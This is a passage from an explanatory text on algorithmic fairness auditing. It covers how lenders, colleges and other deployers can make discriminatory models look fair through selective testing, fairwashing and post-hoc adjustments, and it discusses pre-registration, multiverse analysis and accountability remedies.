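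The usual statistical defence when testing many things at once is to widen the margins of error, but a deployer can abuse this correction because deployers, unlike researchers who p-hack, usually want an insignificant result. On one measure, the racial gap in the survey was 12.1 percentage points, with a margin of 0.3 to 23.8, which excluded zero. After a correction for all 134 yes/no attributes in the data, the margin included zero. A deployer could therefore make a racial gap look like chance by testing race alongside 133 irrelevant attributes.

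The choice of test data can also hide discrimination. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on mortgage applications from Boston, using ten random divisions of the records into training and test data. Logistic regression was the least fair on average. Its approval rates for women and men differed by 20 percentage points, about twice the gap of the others. But on one of the ten divisions, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender could publish that result alone, which would be accurate but would make the least fair model look like the fairest.

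Luck makes such results easy to find. Suppose the real gap in approval rates is 8 points and a test on one sample of applicants has a standard error of 4. A single test has about a 7% chance of showing a gap below 2. The chance that at least one of 20 independent tests does so is

$$1-(1-0.067)^{20}\approx 0.75$$

Nobody has to intend to deceive. An analyst who keeps checking until the figures look right, and then stops, gets the same result.

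### Reporting the whole range

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Psychologists developed the method, and Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to fairness:

1. List the decisions that went into the system, including those nobody thought of as decisions, and the reasonable options for each.
2. Build a version of the system for every combination of options.
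3. Measure the fairness and accuracy of each version.
4. Calculate which decisions account for most of the variation.
5. Publish the full spread alongside the final system.

They tried it on a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to use race and how to group ages, gave 61,440 combinations. Their fairness scores, based on equalised odds, covered the entire range from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair). The most influential decision was how to split the data into training and test sets, which few people would expect to find in a disclosure record. This decision accounted for over a third of the variation in scores by itself and nearly another third in combination with the threshold.

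Simson and colleagues then kept the models the same and varied only the evaluation. They used two ways of grouping races, either kept or dropped some small groups, and tested on seven populations, giving 28 evaluations for each model. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

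These extremes probably exaggerate the problem. Some evaluations use the largest difference between any two racial groups, and the smallest group makes up about one in 10,000 records, so a few people can raise the score to 1. Simson and colleagues also tested the option of leaving small groups out, which they strongly discourage. But the survey of COMPAS papers described earlier found that researchers do leave them out.

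Our lender could run a small multiverse with two estimates of the effect of sex, two lists of unfair pathways and two thresholds. For the table, we assume that pay accounts for 40% of the effect under either estimate and that, as before, 1,000 women apply.

| Effect of sex on income | Unfair pathways | Our applicant's adjusted income | Women approved at 40 | Women approved at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
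| 10 | Pay and hours | 44 | 500 | 250 |
| 10 | Pay only | 38 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 | Pay and hours | 39 | 250 | 0 |
| 5 | Pay only | 36 | 100 | 0 |

The filled record reports the results of changing one choice at a time. Each change to the pathways or the threshold alone left at least 200 women with loans, but changing both together leaves no women with loans.

Our applicant gets her loan in one of the eight combinations. If the lender adds a threshold of 35 to the list, she gets it in five of twelve. The share depends on who wrote the list, so it isn't the probability that she deserves the loan. Simson and colleagues accept that no list of decisions is complete, and they warn against using the method to search for the best score. The amount of computation is a weaker objection, because in their tests a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important decisions almost as well as the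 full set.

### Registering choices before seeing the results

Meding and Hagendorff recommend pre-registration, as do Black and colleagues. Medical and psychological researchers use it to guard against p-hacking. Before testing its system, the lender would deposit a dated plan with a regulator or a public registry. The plan would name the protected attributes, the causal graph, the unfair pathways, the fairness measure and the result that would count as a failure. The lender could change the plan later, for example if it discovered that its advertising had distorted the data, but it would have to date and explain the change. Black and colleagues also recommend that deployers log every analysis they run before choosing a model.

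The plan should give a reason for the chosen measure. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, says that there is no single test for fairness, but that convenience does not justify choosing a particular test. Meding and Hagendorff hesitate to recommend publishing every measure because contradictory results can make fairness seem a matter of taste, though they acknowledge that a full list can expose hidden moral assumptions. The lender could address both concerns by judging itself on one registered measure and reporting the others in an appendix.

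Pre-registration works best when the data don't exist yet, as in a medical trial. The lender already has its old loan records, so it could try 20 analyses in private before registering the one it likes. Registering a plan now and testing it on the next six months' applications would prevent this. The lender could also register several plans and mention only one, but a public registry would expose that.

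A regulator could also run the test itself. Black and colleagues describe "discrimination stress testing", in which the regulator applies a lender's model to invented applicants whom the lender has never seen. Developers who can try repeatedly may learn to pass even a hidden test, so the regulator would have to change the applicants regularly. A test of counterfactual fairness would also require the regulator to use a causal graph to work out what each invented woman would earn as a man. The regulator would then be making the contested judgements itself, and should publish them once the test is over.

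### True explanations that mislead

Suppose the lender that gives men 3 extra points approves anyone who scores at least 40. It can truthfully tell a woman who scores 38 that she would have got the loan with 2 more points. It could just as truthfully tell her that she would have got it if she were a man. As discussed earlier, EU data protection law may accept explanations of this kind, so it matters which of the two the lender gives.

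*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor could catch a company that avoids the second kind of statement. The imaginary company claimed to pick whichever explanation changed the fewest facts about a person, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the company's code and checked ten people found nothing wrong. A check of 100 people found eight explanations that broke the company's stated rule. Larger audits help, but a company can look at the possible explanations first and then announce a rule that favours the one it wants. Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should fix the procedure in advance instead of relying on detection.

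"Fairwashing" means manipulating explanations so that a model looks fairer than it is. Many experiments on fairwashing use a stand-in, a simple model that imitates a complex one so that people can see roughly how it works. Often several stand-ins imitate the original about equally well but differ in how fair they look, and a company can show the fairest-looking one. Suppose the lender with the 3-point rule decides on 500 women and 500 men, and the rule denies loans to 40 women who would otherwise get them. A stand-in that gives everybody the 3 points matches 96% of the real decisions and contains no discrimination.

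Auditors can look for this by checking the match separately for each group, which here would be 100% for men and 92% for women. But every stand-in is wrong about some people, and Hinns and colleagues report that no one can eliminate fairwashing in general. Researchers have also built biased models that evade detection by common explanation software. The software tests a model on artificial records, and the model gives unbiased results on those while discriminating against real people. A lender with a simple rule should publish the rule itself.

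Thresholds that sound legal can also reassure people too easily. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that many technical projects measure legal compliance by the four-fifths rule, the informal US threshold of 0.8 for impact ratios. An employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although it selected 900 fewer women than men. Black and colleagues note that even a smaller gap can count as discrimination if it is statistically significant.

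### Adjusting a system the deployer cannot see

A deployer may also mislead itself. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied the early warning systems that colleges buy to predict which new students are unlikely to complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. Because the vendor controls the model, a college that finds the predictions unfair can usually do little except adjust them afterwards.

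The team had records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica, treated it as closed, and applied six published adjustment methods to its predictions for 42,138 students. One method tried to ensure that, among students who would succeed, the system recognised women and men equally often:

| Students whom the system predicted to succeed | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
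|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among those who did succeed | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Among those who did not | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The gap in the first row shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, which a college could report as a success. But the method narrowed the gap by predicting success for nearly everyone. The second row covers the students who needed help, and advisers would not learn about most of them. The gap between women and men shrank in that row too, from 15.5 points to 10.3, so even a college that published both gaps would appear to have improved. Readers need the error rates themselves to see how many students the method missed.

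Two other methods, as the team implemented them, assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. A college could have truthfully announced that it "corrects predictions for the disadvantaged group" without knowing how the software identified that group.

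When the team set both methods to favour the group with the lower predictions, one changed nothing. The other nearly halved the gap but missed more of the struggling domestic students. A third method brought every group close to a 50% success prediction, which would have flagged half the college for help. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have had to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term.

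McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the published figures while students' burdens stay the same or get worse. They don't regard this as deliberate deception. They studied only one college, used only group measures of fairness, and can't confirm that their replica behaves like the vendor's model. They expect the patterns to recur elsewhere, but not the exact numbers.

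Colleges can start with the contract, which could require the vendor to disclose information about the training data and design decisions, undergo regular audits, face penalties if gaps exceed an agreed limit, and retrain the model if the college asks. However, a few large vendors dominate the market, so a single college has little bargaining power. Audit rights also often fail because the vendor doesn't cooperate or the buyer lacks the expertise to use them. Colleges that buy jointly might get better terms. A college that can't get them can at least avoid calling the system fair.

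### When the discriminatory rule is public

Some discriminatory rules are stated openly. In *Statistical Discrimination*, Starr (2023) describes diagnostic algorithms in many fields of US healthcare that explicitly take race into account and make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with the same symptoms. Starr argues that these algorithms appear to break anti-discrimination statutes, and that the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected generalisations about groups as an excuse for discriminating against individuals. Yet courts, lawyers and legal scholars have largely ignored or even embraced such practices.

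Our lender could likewise publish the sentence "we count lower pay as a fair influence, even where employers underpay women". Readers would know what the lender had decided, but women would still lose loans because their employers underpay them. A signed and dated reason might even protect the policy, since officials may be slower to question one that looks carefully considered.

Only a standard that applies regardless of what the lender discloses can rule out such an entry. Discrimination law sets such a standard for some choices, but someone still has to decide on the many pathways it leaves open.

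### A say for the people affected

One view is that these choices are legitimate only if the people affected take part in making them and can refuse. The lender's analysts have no special authority on questions that evidence can't settle, and our applicant doesn't consent to a policy by reading about it. McConvey and colleagues therefore suggest student boards with authority over fairness criteria, not just a right to comment. Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, could influence Smart Check but not stop it.

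Involving affected people may also improve the analysis. *Causal Humility* notes that they may know of informal kinds of discrimination that official data miss. They may also have different priorities from experts. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could choose among eight fairness measures or define their own. They chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), followed by their own definitions (28 times). AI experts appear to use counterfactual fairness less. The participants' choices give the standard some support, but a lender can't determine which pathways are unfair just from people's agreement that individual circumstances matter.

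A sceptic can reply that the lender will control the process. If it picks the panel, writes the briefing and offers three options that all suit it, the panel's approval only makes the disclosure record more reassuring. The lender could reduce this risk by letting outside organisations choose the members, paying for an adviser who answers to the panel, and publishing dissent. Even an independent panel may not represent everyone's interests. The adjustment helps the woman on 34 but not the man on 39, and a majority might accept a rule that harms a small minority. A panel's vote should therefore never override anyone's legal protection against discrimination.

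The power to refuse can also block improvements. If the panel vetoes the adjustment, the lender's old rule stays in force, and none of the 1,000 women gets a loan. Opponents of a change can keep asking for more evidence, and *Causal Humility* warns that institutions may emphasise uncertainty when it gives them a reason to delay a remedy. A veto could instead send the dispute to an outside body, which would have a deadline and would compare the proposal with current practice rather than with a perfect system. For an entirely new system, the default could be not to launch it.

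Individuals could also have a right to refuse by asking for a human decision, but the value of that right depends on how the human decides. If the loan officer looks only at unadjusted income, our applicant would lose her loan by asking for a human decision.

### Disclosure in place of accountability

A broader criticism is that transparency can replace accountability. A deployer is accountable if someone can demand an answer, judge it and impose consequences. A published record only provides information, and the applicant must still read it, find the flaw and persuade somebody to act. If she doesn't, the deployer can say that its policy was public and nobody objected. McConvey and colleagues similarly argue that fairness figures let a college demonstrate accountability to outsiders while the causes of the inequality remain. *Causal Humility* holds that people need an institution that will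 hear and evaluate their challenges, but it leaves open who should have the right to bring one.

The burden of proof could also shift to the company. Black and colleagues point out that US courts often require people who allege discrimination to show that a gap is too large to be due to chance. They argue that a company claiming its system is fair should have to show that its result is equally robust. By that standard, our lender would have to show that its approval rates hold up on new applicants and under the strongest rival graph.

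An applicant could then take her case to an independent reviewer who could see the full record, reverse the lender's refusal and reopen similar cases. The reviewer could easily deal with a lender that had broken its own published rule. But to overturn the rule itself, the reviewer would need a legal standard for which influences a lender may not count as fair.
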